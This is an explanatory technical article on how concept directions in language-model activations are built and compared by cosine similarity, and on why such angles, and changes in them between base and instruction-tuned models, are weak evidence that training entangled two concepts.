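# Geometric similarity between concept directions as evidence that training entangled two concepts

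## What is a concept direction, and what would it mean for training to entangle two of them?

A concept direction is a vector that stands for one concept, such as cheerfulness or refusal, inside a language model. Researchers compute it from the model's activations, which are the numbers the network produces while it processes a text. They often measure the angle between two directions from the same place in the same model to find out whether the model handles the two concepts in a related way.

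Some researchers use the angle between two concept directions to draw conclusions about training. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Llama-3-8B. The base model was trained only to predict text. The instruction-tuned version was the same model trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the base model, a direction for safety and a direction for attributing minds to non-human things were 97 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. After tuning, they were 122 degrees apart, which Kim and colleagues took as a sign that the tuned model represents mind-attribution as unsafe.

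The question is whether the angle between the two directions supports the claim that training tied the concepts together. If training did, a developer who adjusts the model's safety behaviour should expect its answers about animal minds to shift too. The developer may have no reason to expect that shift if training changed only the angle.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token starts out as a vector, which a stack of layers updates in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs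 of all the layers so far. Information passes between layers through the stream, which does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A model produces a separate activation vector for every token at every layer. "The sentiment direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction at a particular layer, which a researcher has to choose.

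The individual numbers in the vector have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating the weights that interact with it to match, would give a model that behaves identically. The rotation would change every coordinate but preserve the angles between vectors, which is one reason to compare concepts by angle rather than number by number.

### Building a direction from contrastive pairs

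A contrastive pair is two texts that match except for the concept of interest. For example, to study sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses a template for a very short movie review with gaps for an adjective and a verb. The review is positive when the gaps are filled with "incredible" and "enjoyed", and negative when they are filled with "horrible" and "hated".

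To get a direction, one runs all the texts through the model and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position (here, the adjective). Then one averages the vectors from the positive texts, averages the vectors from the negative texts, and subtracts:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

This is usually called the difference in means. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that with paired texts, averaging the difference within each pair gives the same vector. Pairing is useful because what the two texts share tends to cancel. Any systematic difference between them stays in v, whether or not it is related to the concept.

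Suppose the stream had only two dimensions. Two positive reviews give the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two negative reviews give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The sentiment direction is then v = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4).

Most concepts, unlike sentiment, have no natural opposite, so researchers differ over what to subtract. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories that the model wrote, and subtracted the average over the emotions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, contrasted texts that express a concept with the model's ordinary responses, and reused those responses for every concept to save money. The choice of what to subtract somewhat changes the vector for a concept of the same name, and so changes its angles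 with other vectors.

The recipe does find something real. Tigges and colleagues used five different methods to look for the sentiment direction in GPT-2, a small model, and the cosine between any two of the results was at least 0.73 (1 would mean the same direction). The directions from the difference in means and a trained classifier had a cosine of 0.99. Wu and colleagues found that the difference in means was among the best methods they tried for detecting whether a concept is present in a text, but for making a model express a concept, plain prompting worked better than the difference in means and every other method they tried that works on activations.

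### Measuring the angle

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the sentiment direction is (3, 4) and another concept's direction is (4, 3), the products of their matching coordinates sum to 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the second direction is (4, −3) instead, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0 and the vectors are perpendicular. If it is (−3, −4), the vectors point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change its cosine with any other vector. The angles of 97 and 122 degrees from Llama-3-8B correspond to cosines of about −0.12 and −0.53.

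In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. When Tigges and colleagues compared their sentiment directions with a random one, no cosine similarity exceeded 0.024.

### Steering and ablation

An angle is a measurement on a model at rest. To find out what a direction does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream x:

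x → x + c v

The number c sets the strength of the steering, and a negative c steers in the opposite direction. In the two-dimensional example, steering the average negative review with c = 1 gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), which is the average positive review. Steering adds a vector to the stream, as the network's own layers do, but a large c can produce activations that never occur on ordinary text.

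Directional ablation deletes a direction instead. After rescaling v to length 1, one subtracts the component of x that lies along it:

x → x − v vᵀ x

Here vᵀx is a single number, the amount of v in x, and multiplying it by v turns it back into a vector. The rescaled sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8). The average positive review contains 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units of it, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The average negative review contains 2 units, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). After the subtraction, the two kinds of review no longer differ along v.

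Both interventions work on language models. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of a very positive review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. Ablating the direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying real one-sentence movie reviews. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to compute a chess-style Elo rating for each activity. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

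The same arithmetic explains why people draw strong conclusions from angles. Adding the sentiment vector (3, 4) to an activation also moves it 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 units along the other concept's direction, (4, 3). If the cosine were 0, the activation would not move along that direction at all. This movement changes the second concept's behaviour only if later layers use this component of the stream to produce that behaviour, and the vector that best detects a concept may not be the one that later layers respond to.

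### Three claims inside the word "entangled"

People use "entangled" to make different claims, which need different evidence. Braun calls two feature directions entangled whenever they are not perpendicular. *HARC* (2026), which studies directions for harmfulness and refusal, describes the directions of some model families as more entangled based on their cosines. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses the word for behaviour, when steering a model along one cultural dimension also shifts its answers on another. In arguments about safety training, the word usually also implies that training caused the entanglement.

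A researcher might extract one direction for weddings and another for cheerfulness and find that their cosine is 0.4, while other pairs of an occasion and a mood, built from texts of the same kind, have cosines around 0.1. The two directions would then overlap geometrically, meaning that their cosine is reliably different from that of suitable control pairs. Researchers can establish this using activations and a comparison group, without intervening on the model.

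Whether a cosine between two concept directions is unusually high depends on the comparison group. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for workplace values such as integrity and accountability, and found cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 between different values. Such cosines would be extraordinary for random vectors, but they were typical among those values because the same pairs of responses were often used for several values and the directions mostly captured compliance in general.

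The researcher then steers the model towards weddings on neutral prompts and has a judge score how cheerful the output is. A functional link requires that changing one concept's representation changes behaviour that belongs to the other. If the text fills with references to brides and cake but is no more cheerful than before, the directions overlap without a functional link. If the text does become more cheerful, there is a functional link from weddings to cheerfulness. That link may well run only one way, since there is no particular reason why steering towards cheerfulness would produce text about weddings.

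One-way links occur in practice. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along dozens of behaviours and scored how each affected the others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so no single cosine value could have matched both results.

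The overlap between two directions does not always match their effects on behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between directions built from different cues in Qwen-3.5 9B, where steering had no effect on behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that directions for five supposedly separate traits all changed the same behaviour, the model's readiness to act independently. Several of those directions were perpendicular, so comparing angles alone would have missed the link.

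Suppose, finally, that steering towards weddings does make the text more cheerful, but equally so in the base model and the instruction-tuned model. Then instruction tuning is not responsible for the link. Training-induced entanglement is a functional link that a stage of training created or strengthened, so showing it requires measuring the link itself before and after that stage. Measuring the angle before and after is a weaker test, partly because directions move during training anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a single direction, for whether the model seems to be under test, through the training stages of two Olmo models. The base model's direction had a cosine of only 0.72 (in the 7B model) and 0.83 (in the 32B model) with the later ones, or about 44 and 34 degrees, while the later directions were almost identical to each other. The shift between the two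 concepts in Llama-3-8B was 25 degrees. The models and concepts differ, so the comparison is rough, but one direction can move that far by itself between a base model and its tuned successor.

Even if the link between the two concepts did grow from the base model to the tuned one, that would not show which part of the tuning was responsible, because tuning changes a great deal at once. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), for instance, found that post-trained models match human behaviour less closely than their base versions in almost every comparison, across model families and training objectives.

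### Entanglement in the model and correlation in the text

Most writing about weddings is cheerful, a fact about text that anyone could establish by counting words. A model that learns to predict text will pick up this pattern, which can affect the geometry of its concept directions.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how direct the influence can be. How often two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that this regularity forces simple word-embedding models to arrange the months in a circle, and it reports the same shape in large language models. In embeddings of moderate size, the circle survived even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentions two months together, because so many other words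 vary with the seasons. So even if the training text rarely mentions two concepts together, their directions could still line up because the concepts appear near the same other words.

A correlation between two concepts in the training text may well cause a link between them in the model, but it doesn't have to. A model can learn that weddings are usually happy and still write a miserable one without difficulty, handling the occasion and the mood separately. Only an intervention on the model can show whether its computation separates them.

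Both are present in the cultural-values experiment. Dang and colleagues steered three small instruction-tuned models along one of two axes from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. The unwanted movement on the other axis was 0.72 to 0.81 times as large as the intended movement, which is a clear functional link. But the two axes also correlate at 0.47 across countries in the human survey data, and a model could have learned the connection from ordinary text before instruction tuning. Without the same steering experiment on the base models, we can't tell which stage of training produced the link.

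## What else can make two concept directions look aligned?

The cosine between two concept directions depends on how the model represents the concepts, but also on which texts the researcher uses, how many, what they subtract and which layer they look at. These choices can produce a large cosine between concepts that the model handles separately. They can also make the cosine differ between a base model and its tuned version when the relation between the concepts stayed the same. Most of these effects are easy to check for, often with activations the researcher already has.

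### Chance is a low bar

Suppose we pick two random vectors of length 1 in a space with d dimensions. Rotating both together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until the first lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each is 1/d on average. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

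The cosine between two random directions in Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream has a standard deviation of about 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used this random baseline for three models that produce both text and images, and counted a cosine as above chance if it exceeded two standard deviations, or roughly 0.03.

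By this standard almost any cosine is significant. Even Kim and colleagues' cosine of −0.12 for the base version of Llama-3-8B is almost eight standard deviations from zero, and the tuned model's cosine of −0.53 is 34 standard deviations from zero.

Real activations don't spread evenly over all the dimensions. In UniAR, one of the three models that Zeng and colleagues studied, the activations of two random text tokens in the middle layers have an average cosine of 0.75. Much of this comes from a mean that all activations share. Rescaling the activations to length 1 and subtracting that mean lowers the average cosine to 0.17. Zeng and colleagues point out that a difference in means already removes any constant offset, because both averages include it. But activations also vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, and subtraction doesn't change that, so the difference between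 any two groups of texts will tend to lie along those few directions.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much this matters. They took a direction for resisting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B and computed its cosine with 320 random directions. The standard deviation was 0.014, as the formula predicts. When they instead drew 320 random directions from within the top eight principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, the standard deviation was 0.34. Cosines between random vectors in an eight-dimensional space have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35, so the sycophancy direction must lie almost entirely within those eight dimensions. If two unrelated concepts both had directions like that, a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3 between them would not be unusual.

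A better baseline is the cosine between the directions of other concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) built directions for 500 words in Gemma3-27B, each from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, minus the average over 100 other nouns. The cosines between these directions average 0.03, but their standard deviation is 0.28, about twenty times that for random vectors in the same 5,376-dimensional space. Cosines between random vectors would vary that much in a space of about 13 dimensions. Some of the words are related in meaning, but most of the list spans 20 categories, so most pairs are not closely related.

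If directions in Llama-3-8B varied as much as these, −0.12 would be an ordinary value for two unrelated concepts. The tuned model's −0.53 would be about two standard deviations from the average, which is unusual but far from conclusive.

To check for this, one can build directions for unrelated concepts from the same kind of text, with the same number of example pairs, baseline, token position and layer, and see whether the pair of interest stands out. Twenty control concepts give 190 concept pairs, but these are not independent observations because each concept appears in 19 of them. Error bars should therefore come from resampling the concepts, as in Gangloff's *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026). A claim about training requires comparing how much the angles changed. If control pairs typically shift by 20 degrees between the base model and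 the tuned one, a 25-degree shift in the pair of interest is not evidence that training entangled those two concepts.

Another control is to keep the concept's own texts and shuffle the labels, randomly picking which text in each pair counts as positive. This makes a real overlap between two concepts stand out less than it should, because the shuffled directions still contain much of the direction under test. Luo and colleagues tried this too, and the shuffled directions had cosines with the original spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, with a quarter of them above 0.5. The differences within the pairs lie largely along one line. Flipping their signs at random makes their average much shorter, but the average often still lies close to that line, and cosine ignores length. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the part of the average along the line and the part away from it shrink at the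 same rate.

### A shared baseline pulls directions together

Researchers often subtract the same neutral texts for every concept, as Wu and colleagues did. Let μ_A and μ_B be the mean activations on texts about two concepts, and μ_N the mean on the neutral texts. Then

v_A = μ_A − μ_N

v_B = μ_B − μ_N

Suppose that the concepts have nothing to do with each other, and that the three means scatter independently around a common centre, each at a typical distance s. We can measure everything from that centre. Independent vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so μ_A · μ_B, μ_A · μ_N and μ_B · μ_N are all about zero. The only term left in v_A · v_B is μ_N · μ_N = s². Each direction has a squared length of s² + s² = 2s², so the cosine is

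s² / 2s² = 0.5

which is an angle of 60 degrees. The three means form an equilateral triangle, and from any corner of an equilateral triangle the other two corners are 60 degrees apart.

The same thing happens when there is no concept. If someone split a set of texts at random into three equal groups and labeled them A, B and neutral, the group means would differ only by sampling noise, but the two "concept directions" would still have an expected cosine of 0.5.

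If the neutral texts are further from the centre than the concept texts, the cosine is higher. When the neutral mean is at distance s_N and the concept means are at distance s_C, it becomes

s_N² / (s_C² + s_N²)

The cosine is 0.75 when s_N² is three times s_C². If instruction tuning moved the model's representation of neutral texts that far out, the angle between every pair of concept directions would shrink from 60 degrees to 41, even though the concepts themselves had not moved. Negative cosines can arise in the same way. If the neutral texts are the negative examples for one concept and the positive examples for the other, equal distances give a cosine of −0.5.

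The effect can be large, as in Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts. Gangloff used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write up to 90 short texts for each of 201 concepts, such as "group", "rectangle" and "proof by induction", then built directions from the texts in four models. When all the concepts shared one baseline, the mean cosine between two concepts' directions was 0.68 to 0.84. By the formula above, the baseline's squared distance from the centre was two to five times a typical concept's. When Gangloff instead subtracted the average over all the concepts (centring), the mean cosine fell to 0.

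Most of what the uncentred directions shared was a style of writing. When Gangloff added the uncentred direction for "ring" (an algebraic structure) to one of the models at high strength, the model produced strings of "So", "Then", "Let" and "Therefore", even though the baseline was itself a set of mathematical texts.

Centring forces the average cosine to be about zero, so the zero is not a finding in itself. Better evidence for centring is that it made the directions better at separating related concepts from unrelated ones. Gangloff scored texts about each concept on the directions of other concepts, using a scale where the other concept's own texts score 1 and an average text scores 0. With the single mathematical baseline, in a 7B model, texts about a concept scored 0.96 on the next more general concept (as "rectangle" is to "square") and 0.86 on unrelated concepts. With centring, the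 scores were 0.76 and −0.03. Removing the top ten principal components, another common correction, left the mean cosine at 0.78 in the same model.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a similar distortion in a simpler setting. They clustered activations from the small language model Pythia-160m, and the mean cosine between two cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when they subtracted the overall mean. They compare the uncentred case to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in nearly the same direction however far apart they are. They warn against also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, as some researchers do, because the angles would then depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates.

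Centring works only with many concepts. For n unrelated concepts at equal distances from the centre, the expected cosine after centring is −1/(n − 1), which is negligible for 100 concepts but −0.33 for four. With two concepts, the average lies halfway between their means, so the centred directions always have a cosine of −1.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, ran into a similar problem with a related correction on only four emotions. Kuli built emotion directions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, by subtracting neutral recordings from emotional ones. The directions for anger and happiness had a cosine of 0.69, which changed to −0.56 after Kuli removed the main component that the four emotion directions shared. Neither value shows whether the model ties anger to happiness or opposes them. The shared component was not purely an artefact, since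 removing all of it left the steering with almost no effect, although removing half of it made steering towards anger more effective.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the negative images could substantially change what a concept direction stood for in image classifiers, including one for diagnosing skin cancer. The paper recommends first checking that the directions of concepts with a known relation behave as expected.

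For language models, a reasonable practice is to give each concept its own sample of neutral texts, then subtract the mean direction over a large set of concepts. Separate samples remove the noise that two directions would otherwise share, but centring is still needed to remove any systematic difference between neutral texts and all the others. If the cosine is large with one baseline and vanishes with another, it is weak evidence about the two concepts.

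### Shared wording

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for adventurousness and another for tidiness. Each adventurousness pair contrasts the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Would you go skydiving?" Each tidiness pair contrasts the same two answers to a question such as "Do you fold your socks?" The researcher takes the activation at the answer.

Both directions now contain the difference between "yes" and "no". Call this agreement component g, and let a and t be the parts that belong to adventurousness and tidiness. Then

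v_1 = a + g

v_2 = t + g

If a, t and g are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the dot product of a + g and t + g is 1 and both directions have a squared length of 2, so the cosine is 0.5. If g is twice as long as a and t, the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. If the tidiness questions are instead worded so that the tidy answer is "no", such as "Do you leave your socks on the floor?", the second direction becomes t − g and the cosines become −0.5 and −0.8. The researcher can therefore get a strong positive or a strong negative relation between adventurousness and tidiness by rewording the questions.

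Instruction tuning could plausibly change the length of g, because it trains the model to answer questions. If g doubled in length and nothing else changed, the cosine would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and it would look as though tuning had entangled adventurousness and tidiness.

g cancels in the average if half of the questions for each concept are worded so that "yes" shows the concept and half so that "no" does. Researchers can also measure g separately, using questions unrelated to either concept ("Is Paris in France?"), and see how much of each direction lies along it.

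Designs like this are common. The 36 datasets in Braun's experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat use answers such as "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B", and the default set-up takes the activation at the answer token. Braun also compared seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included the answer, an explicit instruction or worked examples. Different formats gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, although they steered the model about equally well. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a network to generate steering vectors, reports that vectors for different concepts can also be similar because of shared prompt templates and sentence structure.

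Shared material, like shared wording, can make two directions look more aligned. Kuli's emotion recordings came from the same ten speakers for every emotion. When Kuli built the two directions in each comparison from different speakers, their similarity fell by roughly a third.

Even without a template, texts about related concepts use related words. To find out how much of the geometry this explains, Gangloff built a second set of concept vectors without using a language model. The method counts the words and two-word phrases in each text, gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and compresses the counts to 512 numbers. It then averages these over each concept's texts and subtracts the average over all concepts, as is done for activations.

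Gangloff then compared both sets of vectors with the hierarchy of mathematical concepts. Every square is a rectangle, and every rectangle is a parallelogram, so "square" is one step from "rectangle" and two from "parallelogram". In the language models, texts about one concept scored lower on another concept the more steps separated the two. In one 7B model, the average score was 0.42 for a concept three steps more general and 0.26 for one five steps more general. On its own, this would look like good evidence that the directions reflect how closely the concepts are related.

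But the word counts showed the same decline. Gangloff used regression to remove the part of the models' scores that the word counts could predict. The remaining scores no longer fell with distance, except at one layer of one model, where the word counts had predicted almost nothing. The match between the directions and conceptual closeness was therefore no stronger than word counts alone would produce.

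Despite this result, Gangloff found evidence that the models do more than count words. A linear classifier was trained on activations to tell whether statements such as "ℤ is an abelian group" were true, then tested on structures it had not seen in training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.85 in the 7B model and 0.98 in the 32B model, while the same classifier trained on word counts failed. The concept directions captured none of this, not even which of two concepts is more general. So a model can represent a relation between two concepts that doesn't appear in the angle between their directions.

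The directions also had little effect on what the models wrote. Gangloff added them while the models answered everyday arithmetic questions, and a second model used as a judge almost never rated the resulting text as more about the concept. The judge did detect a single real sentence about the concept that Gangloff inserted, even though the sentence didn't name it. A direction that mostly reflects the vocabulary of its source texts might well have this little effect, but Gangloff suggests another explanation, that the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective that would be the same for any concept.

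The result may not apply widely, because mathematical texts have an unusually distinctive vocabulary. Removing everything that word counts can predict may also remove real conceptual structure, since the words in a text are related to its meaning. The check is still easy to run, and if word counts alone give two concepts the same cosine as the model does, the cosine is not evidence of anything the model adds. Word counts are identical for the base and tuned models, so they cannot by themselves explain a change between the two. The model's response to the words also has to change, as when g doubled in length.

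### Noise makes angles look closer to 90 degrees

Everything so far can make a cosine too large. Noise usually makes it too small, and this matters most in comparisons between two models.

When a researcher computes a direction from a limited number of texts, the result is the true direction plus an error that depends on those texts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, errors from separate sets of texts are typically almost perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. These errors make the measured vectors longer but add almost nothing to their dot products.

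Let r be the cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction. The dot product of the two estimates is |v|², and each has a squared length of |v|² + |e|², so

r = |v|² / (|v|² + |e|²)

An r of 1 means no noise. For two different concepts, the dot product of the estimates is that of the true directions, but the noise has stretched the lengths by factors of 1/√r_A and 1/√r_B. Therefore

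observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_A r_B)

Suppose the true cosine between two directions is −0.2 in both the base model and the tuned model. If both directions have an r of 0.25 in the base model, the observed cosine is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05. If both have an r of 0.81 in the tuned model, the observed cosine is −0.2 × 0.81 = −0.16. The measured angle grows from 93 to 99 degrees because r rose, even though training didn't change the true angle. An r of 0.25 means the error is 1.7 times as long as the true direction. If the true direction became about 3.6 times as long while the error stayed the same, r would rise to 0.81.

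Such an increase in clarity is a real effect of training, but it is a change in how strongly the model represents each concept separately.

Measuring r is straightforward. One splits the texts for a concept into two halves, computes a direction from each and takes the cosine. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this value as a ceiling when comparing two directions, since even two estimates of the same direction would not reach a cosine of 1. The half-sized samples are noisier than the full one, which has half their squared error. Putting that into the formula for r gives

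r_full = 2 r_half / (1 + r_half)

The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability r of a concept direction from the cosine between the directions computed on two halves of the data. A cosine of 0.70 between halves, for example, implies an r of 0.82 for the full sample. Dividing the observed cosine between directions A and B by √(r_A r_B) then gives an estimate of the true cosine. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies the Spearman–Brown correction to correlations between noisy recordings, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same division for correlations between two observers.

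In practice, r varies a lot. With 100 pairs per concept, Zeng and colleagues found cosines between halves of at least 0.91 for most directions, but 0.45 to 0.84 for some directions built from images. Gangloff reports about 0.70 for the mathematical concepts. Braun found that a direction from 100 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference direction from 500 pairs. Two independent estimates would agree less closely, because if each has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, their cosine with each other is only about 0.81. Braun's cosines are also slightly inflated because the 100 pairs were among the 500.

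Noise alone could explain the shift from −0.12 to −0.53 in Llama-3-8B only if r averaged about 0.23 or lower for the two directions in the base model. Those directions would then be very noisy, and splitting the texts in half would show whether they are.

The correction is unreliable when r is small, because dividing by r magnifies any error and can even give a result above 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two directions are unrelated. They are related if both directions use the same neutral texts, and perhaps also if the texts are only similar, since *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that the differences between captions of the same scene may accumulate in directions related to word choice and sentence structure. A high r doesn't rule out the other problems in this section, because a shared baseline or a shared "yes" is present in both halves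 of the data and so doesn't lower the agreement between them.

Kuli's results show both the use of r and its limits. When the directions came from different speakers, anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Since anger matched itself only that well, correcting for noise would raise its cosine with surprise above 0.9, so the two directions are nearly the same. Even so, the model's activations differed enough between the two emotions that a classifier trained on them could tell anger from surprise with about 90% accuracy. The directions nearly coincide because both consist mostly of what separates excited speech from neutral speech.

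### Layers are not independent samples

Researchers often compute a cosine at every layer and treat agreement between layers as extra evidence. If the cosine between two concept directions is negative in all 32 layers of a model, chance seems an unlikely explanation. The probability of getting 32 negative results by chance would be about one in four billion if the layers were independent experiments.

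Most of what is in the residual stream at one layer is still there at the next. In Gangloff's models, the cosine between a concept's directions at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity took ten or eleven layers to fade. Gangloff got the same numbers with meaningless "pseudo-concepts" built from 90 texts drawn at random. So a direction's persistence across layers isn't evidence that the concept is real.

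The angles between concepts persist across layers even more than the directions do. The full pattern of similarities among Gangloff's concepts had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers, so the cosine between two concepts at one layer largely determines their cosine at the next. If a 32-layer model amounts to about three independent stretches of layers, the probability that the cosine is negative in all of them by chance is one in eight, rather than the one in four billion it would be if all 32 layers were independent. The true probability is higher than that, because the same texts go through every layer, and a sample of texts that happens to push the cosine down at layer 10 will probably push it down at layer 25 as well.

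Zeng and colleagues relate the cosines of seven concepts to steering success. They count each concept once for each of three ranges of layers, which gives 21 points per model. The three points for each concept are not independent, so the usual significance test overstates the strength of the evidence.

Using a single layer avoids the false count, but the best layer can depend on the texts. Gangloff used 30 random halves of the texts to find the layer that best separated the concepts in a 32B model. Layer 24 was best for ten of the halves and layer 60 for the other twenty. A researcher who searches all the layers and reports the largest cosine should do the same for every control pair and compare the largest values. A better method is to keep all the layers, resample the texts, and recompute the curve of cosines across layers each time. The spread of the curves then shows how much the result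 depends on the texts, and 32 layers from one set of texts count as one experiment.

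## Under what conditions does an angle carry information about function?

Even a cosine that passes all these checks describes only where the model's activations lie. Whether steering towards one concept changes behaviour related to another depends on how later layers use those activations. The angle determines this effect exactly in some networks and is unrelated to it in others.

### Reading and writing directions

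Suppose a model measures how much of concept B an activation x contains by taking its dot product with a fixed vector w_B, and B's behaviour is proportional to the result. Call w_B the reading direction for B. Steering towards concept A adds c v_A to the activation, so v_A is a writing direction. The steering changes the reading for B by

w_B · (x + c v_A) − w_B · x = c (w_B · v_A)

If the model reads B along B's own concept direction, so that w_B = v_B, the change is c (v_A · v_B). For directions of length 1, that is c times their cosine. With a cosine of 0.6, steering towards A moves B 60% as far as steering towards B would.

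Nothing forces a model to read this way. Take v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6, and suppose the next layer reads the concepts with

w_A = (1, −0.75)

w_B = (0, 1.25)

Each reading direction responds fully to its own concept, since w_A · v_A = 1 and w_B · v_B = 1, and not at all to the other, since w_A · v_B = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and w_B · v_A = 0. Steering along v_A or v_B therefore leaves the other concept's reading unchanged, so the concepts overlap geometrically without a functional link. The two reading directions have a cosine of −0.6, so a researcher who compared those instead would report the opposite geometric relation between the same two functionally separate concepts.

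Readings like these exist whenever no concept direction is a linear combination of the others, a condition that a few concepts in 4,096 dimensions easily meet. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some crosstalk is unavoidable.

Reading the two concepts separately also amplifies noise. In the example, w_B has length 1.25 instead of 1, so it picks up 25% more of any random noise in the activations. In general, the shortest vector that reads one concept with no contribution from the other has length 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two concept directions. At a cosine of 0.95 the length is 3.2, and a model might perform better with some crosstalk than with that much noise. At −0.53, the value that Kim and colleagues found in the tuned Llama-3-8B, the length is only 1.18, so an angle of that size does little to favor mixing safety with mind-attribution.

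### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Let (1, 0) be the direction for medicine and (0, 1) the direction for harmfulness, and suppose a later neuron triggers a refusal with strength

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For a slightly suspicious request at (0, 0.9), the neuron outputs 0 and the model answers. Steering towards medicine moves the activation to (1, 0.9), which raises the output to 0.9, and the model refuses. Steering towards medicine has changed a behaviour associated with harmfulness, although the cosine between the two directions is 0. The same steering has no effect on an innocent request at (0, 0), because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The effect depends on the starting activation, so a single angle can't capture it.

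Language models can respond in ways that no linear reading could produce. The experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether a model can detect that someone has steered it. If detection depended on one linear reading, reversing a direction that raised detection would lower it. But steering in either of two opposite directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 sampled pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts it was bad at detecting.

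### The direction that detects a concept may not produce it

A probe is a linear classifier trained on activations, and its weights form a reading direction. If the two concepts in the first example vary independently across texts, a good probe for A will resemble w_A, which tilts away from v_B to cancel the interference. A difference in means would give v_A. These two directions can be far apart in practice. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares probe directions with difference-in-means directions for a set of values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes detected the values fairly well and the difference directions steered the model, but at layer 20 the cosines between the two kinds were all between 0.01 and 0.09.

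A difference in means can also detect a concept without producing the related behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A second detector, built from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words, also separated the questions almost perfectly, although its cosine with the first was only 0.11.

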